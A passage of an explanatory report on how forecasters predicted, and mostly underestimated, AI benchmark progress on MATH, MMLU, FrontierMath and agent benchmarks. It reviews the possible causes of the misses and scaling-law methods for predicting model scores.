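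A better clue was how few attempts anyone had made at MATH, because a record set by two or three attempts is weak evidence of what existing technology can do. Under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), a commenter recalled that the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without written-out reasoning or voting. The commenter thought forecasters should have spread their probability more widely for that reason, and pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That single precedent proves little, and the commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.

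Google's own tests support this. Google tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, under the same conditions as Minerva and got the unpublished score of about 20%. So anyone who ran the test could already have measured more than a quarter of the apparent jump from 6.9% to 50.3%.

Forecasters also had little research to guide them on this kind of gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that the literature on AI forecasting had paid little attention to improvements made after a model's main training. They measured such improvements by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same gain:

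| Improvement | Equivalent increase in training compute | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | More than 9 times, on many benchmarks | None |
| Minerva's technical training | More than 67 times in mathematics, about 5 times in science and technology | About 10% |
| Minerva's technical training and majority vote | More than 2,000 times in mathematics, more than 6 times in science and technology | About 10% |

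Most of these figures are minimums, which Davidson and colleagues obtained by finding a model that used the technique and beat a bigger one that didn't. They took the scores from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow, since Minerva's training helped far more in mathematics than elsewhere, while general training usually helps with everything. Voting also requires more computing each time the model is used, with 64 answers taking 64 times as much as one. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at training budgets would have missed most of Minerva's progress.

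### Steinhardt's list of expected gains

After Minerva, Steinhardt tried to list the remaining improvements and estimate what each would add to the MATH score by June 2023. He guessed some of these amounts and based others on Google's results. For example, Minerva's score had risen by about 7 points when the model became 8.7 times bigger. He judged that Chinchilla's balance of size and data was worth as much as making a model four times bigger, which gave about 4 points.

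A year later he reviewed the list. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had raised the record to 69.6% with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The table compares how much he expected each improvement to contribute with his estimate of how much it actually did, in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected, July 2022 | Estimated afterwards |
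|---|---|---|
| A better way of choosing among answers than majority vote | 8, possibly up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly up to 10 | 8 |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | About 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |
| Total | 21 (median, if a large laboratory tried) | 18 |

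His total was close partly because his errors cancelled out. He forgot that developers usually train bigger models on more data, and he underestimated the gain from size. He also hadn't considered that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respect. OpenAI's extra training used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, though GPT-4 may have seen a lot of mathematics earlier.

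The largest item in the second column is also one of the least certain. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. They meant only to teach it to put each step on a new line. Steinhardt suspected that this had also made it better at mathematics, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%. OpenAI did not test this. The new record also came from only 500 problems, which gives it a standard error of about two points, so the smaller items in the table could easily be noise. (They add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3.)

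The first row shows zero because the contest's rules excluded a better way of choosing among answers that Lightman and colleagues found. They paid people to mark 800,000 steps in GPT-4's solutions as right, wrong or unclear, and trained a second model to predict those marks. Picking the solution that this model rated highest raised the score to 78.2%, which is 8.6 points above the record and close to the 8 points Steinhardt had expected. The result did not count because some of the marked solutions were to problems from the MATH test set, although not the 500 used for the final score.

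Almost everything on the list had therefore happened within a year, while Steinhardt's median assumed that only some of it would. This is probably because the improvements were not independent. A laboratory building a new flagship model can make it bigger, give it more data and correct the balance between size and data all at once, and a team trying to set a record will use every published technique that helps.

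Forecasts made by adding up the gains from separate techniques also depend on whether those techniques are likely to be used together. Suppose five techniques would add 4 points each, and each has an even chance of being used. The expected gain is 10 points whether or not they are independent. The chance of gaining all 20 points is 3% if they are independent, but 50% if they all depend on the same project and will be used only if it goes ahead. A forecaster who wrongly treats them as independent will be much too confident that the 20-point gain won't happen. Steinhardt avoided most of this error by keeping his range wide.

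### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

We know much less about why MMLU scores rose so far in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed text and then trained further on human feedback. OpenAI withheld details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

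In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, with the usual five examples in the prompt and no written-out reasoning. GPT-4 also did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the main training, through more compute, better data or a better design, but OpenAI's report doesn't include enough information to separate their effects.

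Steinhardt's list for MMLU included general growth in scale, which he correctly expected to matter most. He also gave a 65% chance that someone would combine Chinchilla's efficient training with Minerva's technical text, and a 20% chance that models would improve by looking up information. GPT-4 set the record without looking anything up. It probably combined efficient training with technical text, but that is a guess.

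One participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Such secrecy has made lists like Steinhardt's harder to write and to check afterwards.

### Does growth in spending explain the surprise?

The 2022 results don't fit the common explanation that forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on training. At the growth rate in Kearns's data, training compute would have risen more than twentyfold between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Chinchilla used less than twice as much compute as GPT-3, yet scored 23.7 points higher on MMLU. On MATH, the expensive step was training PaLM, which raised the score only to 8.8%.

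Spending is a better explanation for 2023. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, which few organizations could afford. If GPT-4 used far more compute than Chinchilla, as seems likely, spending was probably the biggest single cause of the rise to 86.4%, but no one can test this properly without the figures OpenAI withheld. Forecasters already knew that budgets were rising. The trend was public, and two of the six questions in the 2021 contest were about how much computing power different countries and organizations would use.

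Budgets are also a poor guide to who can make progress. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for improvements like these typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many groups can therefore afford to improve a model like GPT-4 even if they could never afford to train one.

### Reasoning models

From late 2024, another method produced gains like Minerva's. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely available model to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can learn from its own successes instead of human solutions, and it often learns to reason at much greater length before it answers.

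The effect was clearest on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That is a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, about the same as Minerva's gain of 2.6 over the previous MATH record. Both records had been very low, and each rose several-fold with a single announcement.

This method was easier to foresee than Minerva's. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues called training the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step", which they had deliberately left for later. Their step-by-step training was already similar, since they kept GPT-4's correct solutions and trained the model on them. Mathematics was an obvious place to start because a program can check the answers. Davidson and colleagues likewise predicted in December 2023 that cheap improvements after the main training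 would continue. But outsiders could not tell when a laboratory would get the method to work, or how well it would work.

Forecasters did well once the jump was public. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but many of them could take o3's score into account, so their accuracy is no evidence that they would have predicted o3 itself. Similarly, forecasts for MATH made just after Minerva were far better than those made the year before.

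Forecasters can deal with this by adding a line to their lists for improvements they haven't thought of. Steinhardt drew a similar lesson from his own review. It is hard to decide how many points to allow for that line. The item Steinhardt forgot on his MATH list was worth about 2 points out of 18, but the 2021 forecasts left out improvements worth more than 30. The difference probably reflects how much people had already tried. By July 2022 Google had shown which methods worked on MATH, and a forecaster could list ways to extend them. In 2021 almost nobody had made a serious attempt, so most of the possible improvements were still unknown.

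## Did forecasting habits and contest design push estimates down?

Forecasters' habits probably did more to lower the 2021 forecasts than the contest's design did. The best-supported explanation is that people expected slow progress on benchmarks that looked hard. Hypermind's entry form may be why the June 2022 MMLU score fell outside the forecasters' 90% interval, but it can't explain the miss on MATH.

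A forecast can underestimate progress because its median is too low or because it assigns too little probability to scores far above the median. Some of the proposed causes produce only one of these errors.

### Hypermind's limit on width

Hypermind capped the standard deviation of some forecasts, which limited how spread out they could be. A cap can stop a forecaster from assigning a reasonable probability to a much higher score, though it doesn't lower the median.

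The upper edge of a bell curve's 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The MMLU result for June 2022 was 10.4 points above the forecast, so a standard deviation of 6.3 points would have put it at that edge. That is a sensible width for a forecast made nine months ahead, and a tight cap could have ruled it out. The MATH result was 37.6 points above the forecast, which would have required a standard deviation of 22.9 points. A bell curve that wide, centered on 12.7%, puts 40% of its probability below the existing record of 6.9%, even though a record can't fall. Raising the cap would therefore not have been enough for the MATH forecasters, who needed a lopsided curve or a higher median.

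Eli Lifland, who published his contest forecasts, reached a similar view. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval only because of the cap. His MATH forecast had not reached the cap. He would have given high MATH scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows. But he was 90% sure that Minerva's 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

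Lifland ranked first on the forecasting site INFER and ninth on Metaculus (*Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland, 2022). Yet in 2021 he expected even slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did on both MMLU and MATH. He still finished slightly above average in the contest's 2022 ranking, 70th of 146, which suggests that many others did just as badly.

The form may even have raised some forecasts, because a forecaster who can only draw a narrow curve has to move all of it up to cover high scores. On a question about computing power, Lifland wanted a lower average and a longer upper tail but couldn't find a way to enter both.

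### Forecasts made without Hypermind

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The group used Elicit, which let it choose any distribution. Minerva's 50.3% fell at around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that models would do better in 2026 than Minerva did in June 2022. A forecast for 2022 from the same group would presumably have put Minerva's score at a much higher percentile.

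Hypermind's prizes averaged only about $20 per forecaster for each benchmark and date, which hardly justified hours of research. But Samotsvety, a well-paid group of proven forecasters, also expected slow progress. This is good evidence against blaming the low estimates on the cap, low pay or a lack of skill, although Samotsvety's forecast is not fully independent of Lifland's, because he belongs to the group.

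Other groups of forecasters also guessed too low. In the first stage of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. They had apparently not taken Minerva into account. Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores in the tournament that Prieto analyzed, even though it offered prize money. His analysis, published by Open Philanthropy (2023), found no link between forecast accuracy on a question and its number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100, so a larger crowd probably would not have helped Hypermind much.

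The platform may have mattered more in the contest's second year. In July 2022, Hypermind's median for MMLU was about ten points below those of Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd. One contest participant thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed, but if so, it is odd that they did better than Steinhardt on MATH.

### Old forecasts and private knowledge

The same participant asked whether Hypermind's second-year figures included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. Old forecasts would have lowered the median, but this explanation fits the figures for one benchmark better than the other.

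If Hypermind's figure was an average of its 2021 forecast and new forecasts as high as Steinhardt's, the share of old forecasts would have to differ between the two benchmarks. For MMLU, the old forecast was 63.4% and Steinhardt's was 82%, so about half the forecasts would have to be old to give 72.5%. For MATH, the corresponding figures were 21% and 73%, so only about a sixth would have to be old to give 64.1%. People may have updated their MATH forecasts and neglected MMLU because Minerva's jump was so noticeable, but this is a guess without the individual forecasts.

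The absence of forecasters with private knowledge is a weaker explanation. The participant who stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score would presumably have entered a high forecast, but one more forecast among several dozen would barely have moved the median. Hypermind's second-year forecasts also closed seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so few people could have known its score by then. One commenter thought he should have used what he knew to make the forecast as accurate as possible, while another argued that people who have promised a company secrecy must not trade on its secrets.

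### Anchoring on the current score

Anchoring means starting from a visible number and adjusting too little. Hypermind displayed the current scores, and the participant who skipped the MMLU question suspected that this lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates.

The starting score forecasters used may also have been too low. Lifland took the MMLU record in 2021 to be 49.8%, but *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists a 2020 version of GPT-3 that scored 53.9%. If other forecasters also started about four points too low, that could explain up to four points of the 10.4-point miss in 2022.

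The AI Digest survey for 2025 offers a rough test of anchoring. As Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain, it was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time. Early and late respondents therefore forecast the same FrontierMath score from very different starting points. The early median for the end of 2025 was so low that o3 had passed it by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the final result of 40.7% and the late median about 10 points above it, which gives these approximate figures:

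| Respondents | Current score | Median forecast | Expected gain in points | Expected gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | 11% | 9 | 1.8 |
| After o3 | 24% | 51% | 27 | 1.2 |

Only the early forecasts look like anchoring. The current score rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40, so late respondents did much more than add the same gain to a higher starting score. Some of their overshoot may come from a difference in testing, because OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 while Epoch AI's own tests gave it at most 18.7%. Raising a forecast after such a result was also reasonable, so the comparison can't separate anchoring from learning.

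Outdated starting figures are clearer evidence. AI Digest took several weeks to update the SWE-bench Verified score shown in its survey, and Epoch AI noticed that some of the lower forecasts seemed to start from the old 55% instead of o3's 71.7%. The outdated revenue figure in the same survey had a similar effect. Displaying an old figure can therefore lower forecasts, but the median SWE-bench forecast was still seven points too high.

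### Straight lines through a few scores

A straight line through early scores will be too low if progress is about to speed up, as it does on an S-curve. But with only two or three scores, the result depends mostly on which ones the forecaster chooses. GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% dates from July 2020 and UnifiedQA's 48.9% from October 2020. A line through those two points reaches 90% in June 2022. If the forecaster also counts the months up to August 2021, during which no newer model beat either score, the line reaches only about 53%. The crowd's forecast of 57.1% is much closer to the flatter line, but we can't tell from this how people arrived at it.

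The crowd expected progress on MATH to accelerate rather than follow a straight line. After June 2022, it forecast annual gains of 8, 10 and 21 points. In log-odds, these gains are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, which is roughly steady progress along an S-curve. Minerva alone added 2.6 in log-odds, so the crowd badly underestimated how fast scores would rise.

Later forecasts are also evidence against blaming extrapolation for low estimates. According to Epoch AI, some AI Digest respondents underestimated progress on Cybench because they did not extend the existing trend. Some overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified because they expected scores to climb quickly through the steep part of the S-curve.

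### Intervals that are too narrow

In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each given as a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before the results were known, that many of these ranges were too narrow.

One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right. For example, if half of a group answers 20% to 50% and the other half 70% to 95%, no result can fall within both ranges, so at least half the group must be wrong. Anyone could have answered 0% to 100%, but few people were willing to give a range that wide. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, among people who expected AI to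 take everyone's job and people who thought it was a fad.

Overconfidence doesn't by itself make forecasts too low, but a record score can't fall, so most of the possibilities an overconfident forecaster neglects are high scores. If a forecaster thinks the record on MATH has an 80% chance of ending the year at 12% and a 20% chance of reaching 45%, her expected score is 18.6%. If she ignores the less likely outcome, her expected score falls to 12%, but her median is 12% in both cases.

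Lifland had this problem on Metaculus too, where he could draw wider curves. His extreme probabilities on yes-or-no questions were nearly always right, but too many numerical results fell in the tails of his forecasts. Prieto found a similar pattern in the Metaculus tournament. When a result was below the forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, results between the 10th and 50th percentiles would be four times as common as results below the 10th.

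The AI Digest survey is evidence that forecasters can avoid this error. Respondents could add ranges that they were 80% sure contained the result:

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
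| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share the respondents claimed. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, whereas Carlini's readers were forecasting at least two. Fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 684 ranges also cover only five results, so they are much weaker evidence than ranges for 684 separate questions would be.

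### Treating hard benchmarks as slow ones

People may assume that AI will need many years to solve a benchmark if humans find its questions difficult. Before the contest, Steinhardt expected MATH to remain hard for models in the near future, and at least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it. Lifland thought MATH looked extremely challenging.

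Lifland later blamed himself for ignoring how quickly models had improved on other new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, they passed the human score in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew more people to work on language models. These explanations fit Minerva well, since Google got most of its gain by improving a model it already had.

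After Minerva, Lifland moved his median date for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad only from 2047 to 2033, but AI won gold in 2025.

Epoch AI found the same reasoning in the 2025 survey. Several dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and some with low forecasts mentioned how hard the benchmark was without saying how that led to their number. On OSWorld, where the median forecast was also too low, the more cautious forecasters thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. But a model can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface.

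Difficulty is still sometimes a useful clue. Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, for example, was slower than the Hypermind forecasters expected. But a low score can mean either that a task is hard for AI or that few people have tried it, and very few had tried MATH in 2021.

### The best of several laboratories

Because the result is the best score of any model, a forecaster who imagines how well a typical new model will do is likely to forecast too low. Suppose each laboratory's next model has an equal chance of scoring 60%, 70% or 80%, and the results are independent. The expected score for any one model is 70%, but the expected best score rises with the number of laboratories:

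| Laboratories | Chance that at least one scores 80% | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 56% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 70% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 87% | 78.6% |

With two laboratories, for example, there are nine equally likely pairs of scores. The higher score is 80% in five of them, 70% in three and 60% in one, so the expected best score is (5 × 80 + 3 × 70 + 60) / 9 = 74.4%. The median of the best score rises more, from 70% to 80%.

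The existing record adds to the effect because a weak new model can't lower it. If the record is 65% and only one laboratory releases a model, the possible outcomes are 65%, 70% and 80%, which average 71.7%.

Laboratories use many of the same methods, so their results are not independent. If their models always got identical scores, more laboratories would not raise the best score. Forecasters who extend the trend of past records also avoid most of the error that comes from confusing a typical model with the best one, because each record was already the best score available. Nobody seems to have shown that the Hypermind forecasters made this mistake. It is also an unlikely explanation for the 2022 jump on MATH, nearly all of which came from one laboratory's paper.

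### The cut-off date

Google published Minerva just in time for the June 2022 deadline, and a small delay would have made the MATH forecast too high instead of too low. When progress comes in jumps, a small change in the deadline can greatly change the best median forecast.

Steinhardt guessed in 2022 that about 1.1 major papers on mathematics would appear each year. If papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the six months after the contest's entries closed is 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%. Over nine months it is 56%. Suppose every such paper would raise the record score from 7% to 50%. The correct median forecast would then be 7% for the six-month deadline (the end of March 2022) and 50% for the nine-month deadline (the end of June), even though the chance of a jump is only 14 percentage points higher.

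The cut-off therefore affects how large a miss looks, but it doesn't consistently push forecasts down. Asking forecasters for the probability that the score will pass each of 20%, 40% and 60% would show more clearly whether they had considered a jump.

### Which causes have support?

Nobody has run an experiment that varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for even the better-supported causes comes from forecasters' own explanations and from comparisons between contests.

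| Proposed cause | Likely effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Treating hard benchmarks as slow | Lower median | Fairly good: forecasters' explanations for MATH and Cybench |
| Narrow intervals | Too little probability on high scores | Good for overconfidence in general, but one-year benchmark ranges in 2025 were well calibrated |
| Anchoring | Lower median | Some: outdated figures lowered some 2025 forecasts |
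| Straight-line extrapolation | Higher or lower median | Weak: the MATH forecasts followed a curve |
| Hypermind's cap | Too little probability on high scores | Plausible for MMLU in 2022, poor for MATH |
| Forecasts never updated | Lower median | Conjecture, and only for the second year |
| Withheld knowledge of GPT-4 | Slightly lower median | One known case, too few to matter |
| Forgetting that the result is a maximum | Lower median | Sound in theory, but no evidence that forecasters did it |
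| Cut-off date | Larger or smaller misses | Clear for MATH in 2022, but no consistent direction |

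## Can a model's score be predicted before it is trained?

A developer can often predict a large model's score fairly well by extrapolating from smaller models that it trains in the same way. The usual method first estimates how well the large model will predict text, then converts that estimate into a benchmark score. It works better for averages over many tasks than for single tasks, and it tends to fail when the small models score near zero or when someone finds a better way to train. People outside the laboratory usually lack the figures they need to use it.

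### From size and data to loss

To calculate a model's loss on a text, take the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues modeled the loss at the end of training as

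L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as size and data grow.

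The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colors in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their own constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give these losses:

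| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With the original constants, an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla. Its predicted loss with the new constants is 1.95, which is lower than Chinchilla's 1.97.

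### From loss to a score

The second step fits an S-curve to the losses and scores of existing models. Gopher and Chinchilla are enough for a rough example:

1. Corrected for guessing, their MMLU scores of 60.0% and 67.6% are −0.13 and 0.27 in log-odds, a gain of 0.41.
2. Chinchilla's loss was 0.0257 lower than Gopher's, so each reduction of 0.01 in loss was worth about 0.158 in log-odds.
3. A model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between size and data, would have 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.921, which is 0.0527 below Chinchilla's.
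4. That reduction is worth 0.83 in log-odds, for a total of about 1.1. Converting back gives a predicted MMLU score of 81%.

With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the prediction is 88%.

The example also shows how much such predictions depend on which models are used to fit the curve. If we fit it to GPT-3 and Gopher instead, it predicts that Chinchilla will score 95%, 27 points too high. The formula puts the losses of GPT-3 and Gopher only 0.009 apart, but Gopher scored 16 points higher, probably because DeepMind used better data. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality, so it is safer to fit the curve to models with the same data and training method.

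*Item Response Scaling Laws* describes a common variant of the method that predicts loss directly from compute and measures it on the benchmark's own questions. This makes the loss more relevant, but the forecaster needs a separate formula for each benchmark.

### A backtest on MMLU and BIG-bench

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI tested the two-step method on models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures. Owen used the loss formula to convert each model's size and data into the compute that an ideally balanced model would need to reach the same loss. By this measure Chinchilla is well ahead of Gopher, though they used about the same amount of compute. Owen then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and compared the predictions with the stronger models' results.

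Owen's predictions of average scores on whole benchmarks were off by 6 percentage points on average for models trained with ten times as much compute as those the predictions were based on, and the error grew as that gap widened. Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2022 MMLU score by 10.4 points, but they had a harder task because they had to guess what laboratories would build, while Owen already knew each model's size and data.

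Single tasks were harder to predict than averages. Owen's method had an error below 10% on more than half of the BIG-bench tasks, but its errors on others were far larger, especially on some multiple-choice tasks. On some tasks, scores stay flat and then rise sharply at a certain scale, and a curve fitted to the flat part gives little indication of the rise. Averages are smoother because these rises happen at different scales for different tasks.

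### Why wrong options matter

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-option question. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 (−ln 0.4) in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would not show whether the model will get the question right.

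To measure how scoring affects predictability, researchers followed individual questions from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave the correct answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the answer options, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

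Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, since moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the score in complicated ways. Owen's results suggest that they matter less for a broad average like MMLU than for a single task. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, but nobody has shown that this works. These probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude. The explanation also doesn't apply to MATH, whose questions aren't multiple choice.

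### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of advance prediction about GPT-4, neither about MMLU or MATH. The first predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code. Shortly after training began, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is compute, c is the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the prediction was highly accurate.

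The second was GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, the programming test. OpenAI extrapolated it from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

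OpenAI's selection of problems made this prediction easier. Its formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI kept only problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts. For a benchmark like MATH in 2021, that rule could have excluded many of the problems that mattered most.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, the Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a decision by its merits instead of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training future models.

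### How far ahead can the method reach?

Extrapolating across a thousandfold difference in compute is unusual. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often a model from Pythia, a public family of models, would solve grade-school math problems. Their target was the version trained with the most compute. Predictions from compute were reliable only if the data included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The study used one family of models and 128 problems from the benchmark, so the limit could differ for other models or benchmarks.

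Even over shorter distances, the relationship between loss and scores is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

A new method may help when small models score near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a benchmark easier by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. Small models then solve some of the problems, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger. In its simplest form, the curve is

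score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the strength of the hint, and the three βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the prediction for the original benchmark.

In their best-known test, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³. They used a stronger form of hint, in which a second model, given the solution, influenced each word of the answer. Their prediction came within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP still left the ordinary curve 12 points too low. Across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

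These tests used models whose scores were already available, so the method has not yet been shown to work on future models. In 2021, when the best models scored below 7% on MATH, it might have helped predict scores, but only for larger models of the same kind. A perfect forecast of PaLM's score would still have missed the 41.5 points that Google then added through training on technical material and majority voting.

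### When the same compute buys a higher score

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much such improvements change the relationship between compute and scores. They collected results for thousands of open models, most of which had been trained further after their main training. For each amount of main training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether these estimates held for later models.

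On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. That margin is wide, since even a share of 4%, twice the target, would fall within it. Zhang and colleagues also compared only models within the range of compute they had already covered, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top score on the hardest MATH problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, though later models of that size may have trained on more data. A forecast based on compute alone can therefore become outdated quickly, especially in mathematics.

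### Forecasts for agents

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) adapted the two-step method to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. They compared compute with release date as the starting point. They also replaced loss in the middle step with two general measures of ability, a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and a single number that summarizes the model's results on other benchmarks.

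Each combination was backtested on 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. The table gives the typical error for the best models in percentage points, with large misses given extra weight.

| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute did whenever the forecast used an intermediate step, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in training methods. But few models were the best of their time, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the differences could be partly due to luck.

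For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then score from Elo rating. Their predictions for January 2026 can be compared with the median forecasts of AI Digest's respondents, who were also forecasting about a year ahead, and with the results recorded for 2025.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest respondents | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
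| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

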